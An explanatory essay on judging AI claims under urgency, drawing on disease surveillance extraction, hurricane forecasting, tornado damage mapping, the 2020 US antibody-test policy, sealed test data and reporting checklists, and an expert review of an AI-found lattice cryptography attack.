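Early warning depends on extracting the disease, place, date and number of cases from thousands of news articles and bulletins in many languages. Researchers can test AI on this more basic task at any time. In August 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre announced the results of an exploratory study of AI for this work. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) states that AI can help bring the scattered information together faster than manual review, but that human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

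*The Digital Health Perspectives*, a technical report that the centre had published in July, describes a broader programme of this kind. Its researchers used large language models to extract facts from sources that feed EIOS, and combined several models so that one could make up for another's mistakes. They built working prototypes that would need more development before routine use. The report lists the models' weaknesses, including that they tend to invent facts and are slow to take in new knowledge. Both weaknesses matter more in an outbreak, because a false case count can start a rumour and the disease may be missing from the models' training data.

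Speed alone is a poor reason to adopt such a program, because it may copy numbers incorrectly. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) gives error rates for a similar task, extracting records of outbreaks from published research. Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the program finds.

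| Records of how many people fell ill | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zika | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Lassa fever | 0.83 | 0.75 |

If the correct list for Lassa fever had 100 entries, the program would find 75 of them, miss 25 and add about 15 wrong ones. An epidemiologist could use that list as a first draft but not as a count. A team that had tested the program only on Zika would have expected far fewer errors. When writing reports, the program is instructed to base every claim on the extracted records and to state what is missing. That should reduce invented facts, but it can't recover entries that the extraction missed.

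Other tests measure completeness, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *EpiGIS pro*, a disease-mapping platform, Anthropic's Claude successfully processed 326 of 353 articles, at an average of 23.5 seconds each, and filled in the type of disease every time. That 100% completeness doesn't show that the entries were correct, since a program that wrote "influenza" in every record would get the same score. *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease* used a better method, in which two people independently checked a language model's work on WHO's outbreak reports. They annotated 20 reports themselves and judged 100 pairs of events, labelling each pair as cause and effect, for example, or as unrelated. Because the pairs came from the model's own output, that part of the check could reveal wrong links but not events the model had overlooked.

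Ishikane and colleagues in Japan ran a randomised trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*. Five experienced reviewers extracted information from papers on mpox, sometimes with summaries from OpenAI's o3 model and sometimes without. The average task took 27.5 minutes with the model and 34.5 without it. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the estimated saving was 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. The reviewers completed only 20 tasks, too few to rule out that the model made no difference.

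The trial also reported perfect accuracy, but *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) argues that this is much less impressive than it sounds. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in fields such as theme, time and place, which a reader could find in the abstract. None of the fields covered the numbers that an evidence review needs. Newer models would probably do better than o3, but showing this would require a harder task. Even so, a small trial with public code, followed by public criticism, is a better start than Alibaba's claim of 96%.

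### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters were routinely checking their predictions long before AI. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts its position every six hours, up to five days ahead. It later measures each forecast's error as the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The centre also scores a simple baseline forecast based on the storm's current motion and the typical behaviour of past storms. Forecasters can test a new model alongside existing ones, on the same day and the same storms.

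The centre has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The centre ranks the model among its best tools. Anyone who has to organise an evacuation can understand the value of an extra day, and the claim includes a comparison with earlier models.

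In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. Lowry found that the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched them on strength. The official forecasts are hard to beat because experts make them after looking at many models, and they can consult DeepMind's too.

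"Up to 30%" is the best figure, not the average. Lowry's comparison also covers only the first part of the Atlantic season, which usually peaks around 10 September. Forecasts made six hours apart for one storm tend to share the same error, so 20 forecasts of one hurricane provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests. But the remaining storms would soon add to the record, and a model that had only been lucky in August could lose its lead by November.

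Forecasters still make the official forecast themselves. That seems sensible for storms unlike those in the training data, and it also prevents one model's bad prediction from going straight to the public.

### A damage map after a tornado

In disaster relief, AI can learn from data on the emergency itself. *Rapid Building Damage Assessment Workflow* (2023) describes how Caleb Robinson and colleagues worked with the American Red Cross to map damaged buildings from satellite images after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023. People first labelled examples of damage in the new images. The researchers then trained a model on those labels and used it to assess the rest of the buildings. The process took less than two hours per satellite scene.

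The researchers compared the map with damage data collected after the disaster. For damaged buildings, the model's precision was 0.86 and its recall was 0.80. For every 100 damaged buildings, it would find 80, miss 20, and wrongly flag about 13 undamaged ones. A relief team could reasonably use such a map to decide which streets to visit first, but not to refuse help to a family whose house the model had marked as intact.

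Training on fresh images avoids much of the trouble that AI models for reading COVID-19 scans had at new hospitals, because the model learns from the same satellite, light and type of building that it has to assess. However, people must label new examples after every disaster. Tornado damage is also easy to see from above, whereas a flood can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof untouched. The test covered only one town, so it can't show how well the method would work elsewhere. It also measured the accuracy of the map, and finding out whether people got help sooner would require a different study.

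### Why storms build a record and new diseases do not

Several differences between hurricanes and new diseases make it much easier to find out whether a hurricane model deserves trust.

| | Path of a hurricane | Spread of a new pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Past examples | Thousands of storms | None, or a few small outbreaks |
| Time until the first score | Hours to days | Weeks or longer, once testing works |
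| Correct answer | A position that satellites can see | Infections, many of which nobody tests for |
| Effect of the warning on the outcome | None | People may act and slow the spread |

An average Atlantic hurricane season has about 14 named storms, so forecasters get more than a dozen largely separate tests in a few months. Bundibugyo virus, by contrast, had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, in 2007 and 2012. A model that correctly predicted the spread of both could have done so by chance, and both were much smaller than the 2026 outbreak.

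Hurricane forecasts remain easy to score after people act on them, because evacuating a city saves lives without changing the storm's path. Outbreak warnings are harder to score. After the Ebola warning, Uganda postponed its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations to keep travellers from spreading the virus. As with COVID-19 forecasts, few infections afterwards could mean that the warning was wrong or that acting on it limited the spread. A fair test could compare places that acted on a warning with similar places that didn't.

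Familiar diseases fall in between. Seasonal flu returns every year and officials publish counts every week, so Google's epidemic forecasting system could build a convincing record of live forecasts in one winter. That record is good evidence of how well the system will forecast next winter's flu, but weaker evidence of how well it would forecast a virus with an unknown incubation period and an unreliable test, because forecasters didn't have to guess flu's incubation period or the reliability of its tests.

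Tests on past outbreaks can fill only part of the gap. In *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave modified early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured the models' sensitivity. All three diseases were well known by the time companies trained these models. A model that recognises COVID-19 from a description of the first patients may be remembering what doctors wrote later, the same temporal leakage that inflated the results of Google's backtest. Sensitivity also means little without a false-alarm rate. A cleaner test would run a model on each day's case reports from now on and keep a dated list of everything it flagged.

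The European project PANDAI plans a broader test. The University of Oxford leads the project, which has WHO as a partner, an €8 million grant and three years to build a surveillance model, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *€8 million Horizon Europe grant to launch next-generation initiative*. The team will validate its platform on diseases spread by insects, like dengue; through the air, like influenza; and by direct contact, like mpox. It hopes this will help the platform generalise to "Disease X", a placeholder name for a pathogen not yet identified.

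Covering three routes is better than covering one, but success on all three would not by itself show that the model would work on a fourth disease whose data were not used to build it. The team could come closer to showing this by building the model without any data on mpox, for example, and then testing it on mpox. Researchers would still know how the epidemic had ended, so they would have to finalize the model and its settings before looking at the results.

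## Judging a claim when waiting for evidence has a cost

In the first weeks of an outbreak, a hospital may have to decide whether to use an AI tool long before anyone can test it properly. Using it straight away may harm patients if it doesn't work, but if it does, patients who arrive during the test miss the benefit. Much of the disagreement about evidence in emergencies is over how to weigh these two risks.

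### The dispute over emergency standards

In *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* (2020), the ethicists Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University and Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University argued that crises are no excuse for lower scientific standards. They were answering the view that large randomised trials "are not always feasible or ethical" in critical situations.

*Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in pandemics, lists five conditions for a worthwhile study. The study should address an important gap in the evidence, have a rigorous design, follow an analysis plan registered in advance, report its results completely and promptly, and have a realistic chance of finishing while the answer is still useful. The main example is hydroxychloroquine. Researchers in North America had registered more than 18 trials of the drug, with over 75,000 patients in total. These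 trials tested nearly the same idea, competed for patients and left other ideas untested. The RECOVERY trial later settled whether the drug helped hospital patients, using fewer than 5,000 of them.

In a passage reproduced in *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020), London and Kimmelman also asked regulators not to grant emergency authorisation to treatments of unproven merit, and to point patients to trials instead.

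The opposing view is that waiting is also a decision, and that it can lead to deaths. *Waiting for Certainty on COVID-19 Antibody Tests — At What Cost?* considers whether antibody tests could identify people who might safely return to work under looser precautions. It acknowledges that nobody yet knew how accurate the tests were or whether antibodies protected people. *The resilience of public science and effectiveness of policy handling* strongly favours research in emergencies, but accepts that some arguments against it are reasonable and need an answer. It notes that the first medical advice on COVID-19 had to rest on scientific first principles because the infection was new.

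The two positions differ less than they appear to. London and Kimmelman object to bad studies and premature endorsements, which doesn't require doctors to do nothing. But they were writing about treatments, and a hospital considering an AI tool still has to decide whether to use it while it is being studied.

### What waiting costs

An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose an emergency lasts 52 weeks and patients arrive at a steady rate. A tool that works saves 2 lives per 1,000 patients, and a tool that fails costs 1, perhaps by sending infected people to the wrong ward. Only 10% of such tools work. Using one immediately gives, on average,

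0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7,

a loss of 0.7 lives per 1,000 patients. Now suppose a perfectly reliable test takes four weeks, and the hospital uses the tool for the remaining 48 weeks only if it passes. The average becomes

0.1 × 2 × 48/52 = 0.18,

a small gain. Waiting costs very little here because there was probably nothing to wait for.

If 60% of tools work and each failure causes only 0.1 deaths, immediate use becomes the better choice. It saves a net 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.16 lives, while testing first saves 0.6 × 2 × 48/52 = 1.11. Testing first would be better only if the test took less than about 12 days.

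In general, let p be the share of tools that work, B the lives a working tool saves, H the lives a failing tool costs, and t the share of patients who arrive before the test ends. Testing first is better when

(1 − p) × H > p × B × t.

The left side is the expected harm from using a bad tool, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. With a four-week test and the first example's values for B and H, immediate use is better only if more than 87% of tools work. If the harm from a failure is only 0.1, the threshold drops to 39%.

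People can disagree about p, but the record from 2020 gives little reason to set it high for diagnostic tools. H varies much more from tool to tool. A program that drafts situation reports can do little damage if someone reads the draft, but a tool that reads scans can start an outbreak on a ward if it clears infected patients.

The steady flow of patients is the least realistic assumption in these examples. If half of all patients arrive in the first four weeks, t is 0.5 instead of 0.08. Testing first is still better in the first example, where it gains 0.1 and immediate use loses 0.7. In the second example, testing first gains only 0.6, about half as much as immediate use.

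### Randomised rollout

A hospital can give the tool to a random half of patients during the test, rather than to everyone or no one, and then to all patients if it works. The table shows the average number of lives saved per 1,000 patients over the year.

| Policy | 10% work, a failure costs 1 | 60% work, a failure costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use immediately, never test | −0.70 | 1.16 |
| Test for four weeks, then use if it passes | 0.18 | 1.11 |
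| Random half for four weeks, then everyone if it works | 0.16 | 1.15 |

The randomised rollout is never the best policy in the table, but it comes within 0.03 of the best in both cases, which makes it attractive to people who can't agree on how likely the tool is to work. It is also the only one of the three policies that measures what happens to patients when doctors use the tool, since a test on stored records can measure only accuracy.

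A shortage often makes randomisation easy to defend. If trainers can prepare only two hospitals a week to use an AI tool, 20 hospitals will take ten weeks, and some must wait whatever the order. Drawing lots for the order does not slow the rollout. Researchers can then compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting in the same week, so a new wave or a better treatment affects both groups.

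The trial would be hard to finish in four weeks. If 9% of patients normally die, it would need more than 600,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 2 lives per 1,000, and few countries could enrol that many in a month. If it took half a year, the randomised rollout in the first example would lose about 0.08 lives per 1,000 patients, because so many people would be exposed to a tool that probably doesn't work.

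One solution is to measure something that changes sooner than deaths, such as how quickly infected patients reach isolation. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* gives examples of both kinds of outcome from tools in live use. In a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with a decision tool. In a study of 20,506 patients, prompts from a machine-learning system raised the share who had a recorded conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. Recorded conversations are a less direct measure of patients' health than deaths, but researchers can measure them sooner. Another solution is to discard most of the bad tools before any patient is exposed to them, which requires existing test data.

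### Antibody tests in the United States

In 2020, American regulators tried a version of immediate use with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood. The tests weren't AI, but as with AI, the claims made for them were percentages that few buyers could check.

From 4 February, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could authorise a COVID-19 test for emergency use if it reasonably believed the test "may be effective". Full approval requires reasonable assurance that a product is safe and effective (*Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*). Even the lower standard caused delay at first. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) report in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that American public health laboratories were not authorised to diagnose anyone until 29 February.

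On 16 March the FDA went much further for antibody tests, allowing companies to sell them after validating the tests themselves and notifying the agency, without submitting any data. The FDA listed these tests on its website, and many buyers mistook the listing for approval.

More than 175 antibody tests came onto the market, some from established companies and others from sellers who had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it wrongly believed could diagnose current infections. Their manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%, so about 80 of every 100 people without antibodies would have tested positive. False positives were the more dangerous error because politicians were describing antibodies as a way back to normal life.

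The FDA tightened the rules on 4 May. Commercial manufacturers now had ten business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data, and the agency set minimums of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The National Cancer Institute had begun checking tests independently. By spring 2021 the FDA had barred 240 tests from distribution, but it never recalled those already sold.

The new thresholds were an improvement, but a test could meet them and still give misleading results. Companies needed to test only 30 samples with antibodies and 75 without. A test that detected 27 of the 30 would just meet the 90% sensitivity threshold, but its true sensitivity could be as low as about 73%. Low prevalence was a bigger problem. If 5% of 1,000 people have had the virus, a test that exactly meets both thresholds gives 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones. FDA officials Shah and Shuren warned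 about this at the time in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* and suggested that some people might need two tests. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 94% of people positive on both would really have antibodies.

Shah and Shuren also defended the March policy. Antibody tests were not meant to diagnose current infections, so the agency considered errors less serious, and researchers needed the tests to find out how far the virus had spread. The agency's estimate of H was reasonable for a survey but not for a person deciding whether to visit an elderly parent, and the policy did little to separate the two uses.

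By February 2021 the agency had changed its view of the policy. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's work on tests, called it "flawed" in a medical journal, CNN reported. In a passage quoted by Quartz, they wrote that other factors may have played a part but that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". Their two main lessons, according to Fierce Biotech, were to keep unauthorised tests off the market and to build the capacity for independent checks before the next outbreak.

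The FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) lets the agency tolerate unauthorised tests in an emergency after weighing the need for them, their benefits and risks, the alternatives, and any safeguards that could limit harm from false results. These safeguards include joining a government evaluation programme and telling buyers that the FDA has not reviewed the test. The agency intends to reconsider the balance as the emergency develops and to end the policy once authorised tests can meet the need.

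This seems wiser than a ban. When the FDA first considered relaxing its rules on COVID-19 tests, it had authorised only one, and supplies were limited. The mistake with antibody tests was to allow sales without requiring data or arranging an independent check. The new guidance is non-binding, however, and covers laboratory-type tests of samples, so it does not directly address programs that read scans.

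### Sealed test data

For AI models that read chest scans, Britain built something close to the independent check that Shuren and Stenzel wanted. In May 2020 the health service's AI laboratory began collecting chest images for the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, which had more than 60,000 images from over 27 hospital trusts by February 2022. The organisers kept some of these from developers so that models could be tested on images they hadn't been trained on. NHS England's *New opportunity to test AI driven COVID-19 models* compares this to schools not handing out an exam in advance.

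In 2021 the laboratory and its partners used the database to test five models, according to NHS England. One came from a research team, one from a global company and three from start-ups. For each model, the testers:

1. assembled images that suited its intended use and had played no part in its training;
2. ran it on a secure cloud system, so the developer did not have to reveal its design;
3. applied statistical tests chosen in advance, including comparisons by age, sex, ethnicity and scanner;
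4. sent the results to the developer.

The second step answers the usual objection that testing would expose trade secrets. The fourth is disappointing because NHS England's account gives no scores and doesn't name the models, so it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to buy one. The exercise also came too late for the first wave. NHS England fairly calls it a proof of concept.

Sealed data are most useful for filtering out bad tools. Suppose 10 of 100 tools work, and a sealed test passes 9 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 that don't. Half of the 18 passing tools work, so the test has raised p from 10% to 50%. With the figures from the first example, using a passing tool immediately would gain 0.5 lives per 1,000 patients instead of losing 0.7, and a randomised rollout would be easier to justify.

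A sealed test set becomes less reliable with use, because a developer who gets a score, changes the model and tries again gradually fits the model to the test. Limiting the number of attempts and adding new images would help. A country can't store scans of a disease that doesn't exist yet, but it can prepare the rest of the system, including the agreements with hospitals, the secure computers and the choice of statistics. The 4C Mortality Score benefited from this kind of preparation. The US Forecast Hub's common format and public archive could similarly be ready for a new disease.

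### Live evaluation and reporting standards

A tool that passes a sealed test may still fail on a ward, for instance because staff ignore it or trust it too much. A cautious hospital can first run the tool with its predictions hidden, as Oxford did with CURIAL-Rapide, then let a few doctors use it under close observation, and only then start a large trial.

DECIDE-AI, published in May 2022, is a checklist for reporting the middle stage. A panel of 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. The items include how researchers trained the users, how often users disagreed with the system and why, what errors occurred, whether anyone came to harm, and whether the software changed during the study.

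Two other standards cover prediction models more generally. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper should report, whether the model uses machine learning or older statistical methods. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the 2019 PROBAST checklist. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it, and it covers issues that the 2019 version left out, such as faulty ways of correcting for a rare outcome in the training data.

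Researchers could have avoided many of the problems in the COVID-19 papers by following these documents. The evidence so far on whether researchers follow them is discouraging, although most of it is too early to be a fair test of the newest standards.

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues | 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, against DECIDE-AI | 30% of AI-specific items reported, 85% of general ones |
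| Partheniadis and colleagues | 53 studies of COVID-19 prognostic models | 28% of TRIPOD+AI items for machine learning, 38% of TRIPOD items for older methods |
| Singh | 522 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics, before and after TRIPOD+AI | Confidence intervals in 19% before and 17% after |

Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, found that none of the 19 studies cited the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. About half had appeared by the month DECIDE-AI was published, and the rest may well have been under way. The reviewers also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent, so some of the studies may not have had doctors using the system. Those studies could not have reported whether doctors agreed with it.

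Timing also explains part of the 28% adherence to TRIPOD+AI that Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*. Nearly all the papers came out in 2020 or 2021, before TRIPOD+AI was published in 2024. The 38% for older kinds of model is more worrying, because it measures adherence to the original TRIPOD checklist, which had been available since 2015. Only 16 of the 53 studies said they followed that checklist, and none fully reported how the number of patients was decided.

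Of the three, only Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, directly compares reporting before and after the guideline. Singh worked alone and read only abstracts, and many of the later studies probably began before the guideline existed. Still, reporting did not measurably improve in 18 months. Singh suggests that journals should require a completed checklist with each submission, since earlier research found that this worked better than endorsing a guideline. That seems right, and it would take journals little effort.

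Poor reporting also makes the newer tools harder to use. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original PROBAST because so many papers lacked the details needed for the AI version. A full assessment would mostly have measured what the papers left out. Even complete reporting can't make up for tests that nobody ran. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review, covered 75 studies on sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 gave an AUC, 38 reported calibration and three included a prospective evaluation.

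### A claim that experts could check in two weeks

Some urgent claims are much easier to check. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers mathematical results that its AI had found about lattice cryptography. This type of cryptography protects messages using hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because future quantum computers could break older systems. Anthropic's main result was a new quantum attack on some of these grid problems, which would have been an emergency if the attack had been practical.

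The results came with machine-checked proofs, in which a computer verifies every logical step. Anyone with the files can repeat the check and get the same answer at any hospital, without recruiting patients or waiting for outcomes. A proof that covers every case of a problem also holds for new cases, whereas a model trained on scans can fail on a new scan.

But people wanted to know whether their data were safe, and a correct proof did not settle that. Knodel (2026) makes this point about verified proofs in general in *How to Respond Not if but When*. The attack becomes relatively faster as one part of the system grows, but real systems have a fixed size. To see why that matters, suppose for illustration that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the problem, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴.

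| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ steps | 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps |

The new attack is an advance for very large problems but useless at size 256, the fixed size in the two American standards concerned, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those standards gain strength by adding more components of that size.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, compared the attack with earlier ones in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's findings. It found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards.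 The panel expects the attack to improve and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, at the highest security level each application can support.

One part of Anthropic's report could not be checked this way. The company said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on those with less structured grids. How convincing a failed search is depends on the effort behind it, just as a model's best score means little without the number of models tried. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

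The panel launched amid online rumours of an AI breakthrough, though no public evidence had confirmed a practical break (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Knodel thinks announcing the group fed the speculation. Even so, experts saw the results before the press reported them, and the public got the claim and an outside assessment on the same day. When Alibaba announced its 96% figure in February 2020, no panel had seen the data. A medical panel could not have tested the program on new patients in two weeks, but it could have asked who the test patients were.

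### Questions for an urgent claim

The quickest questions come first, because a bad answer to one of them may make the rest unnecessary.

1. What does the tool do, for whom, and what will staff do differently because of it? If the developer can't say, there is nothing to test yet.
2. What happens when it is wrong, and can anyone undo the mistake? An editor can correct a bad summary, but a ward can't easily undo an infection.
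3. How often have similar tools worked on new cases? If nobody has kept count, a low estimate is safer than the developer's.
4. What can an outsider check this week? It might be a proof, a program run on sealed data, or a forecast rerun with the figures available at the time.
5. Does it beat the simple method people already have, such as the patient's age, a short questionnaire or last week's number?
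6. Where did the test cases come from, how many were there, and did the developers fix the model and its predictions before they knew the outcomes? The number of versions they tried belongs here too.
7. How many people will need a decision before a better test could finish? This is the real cost of waiting, and in a fast wave it can be most of them.
8. If use starts now, who gets the tool first, who counts the results, and what result would end its use? Chance should decide the first part where it can, and someone other than the developer should do the counting. The stopping rule has to be in writing before the first patient, because once staff depend on a tool it is hard to take away.
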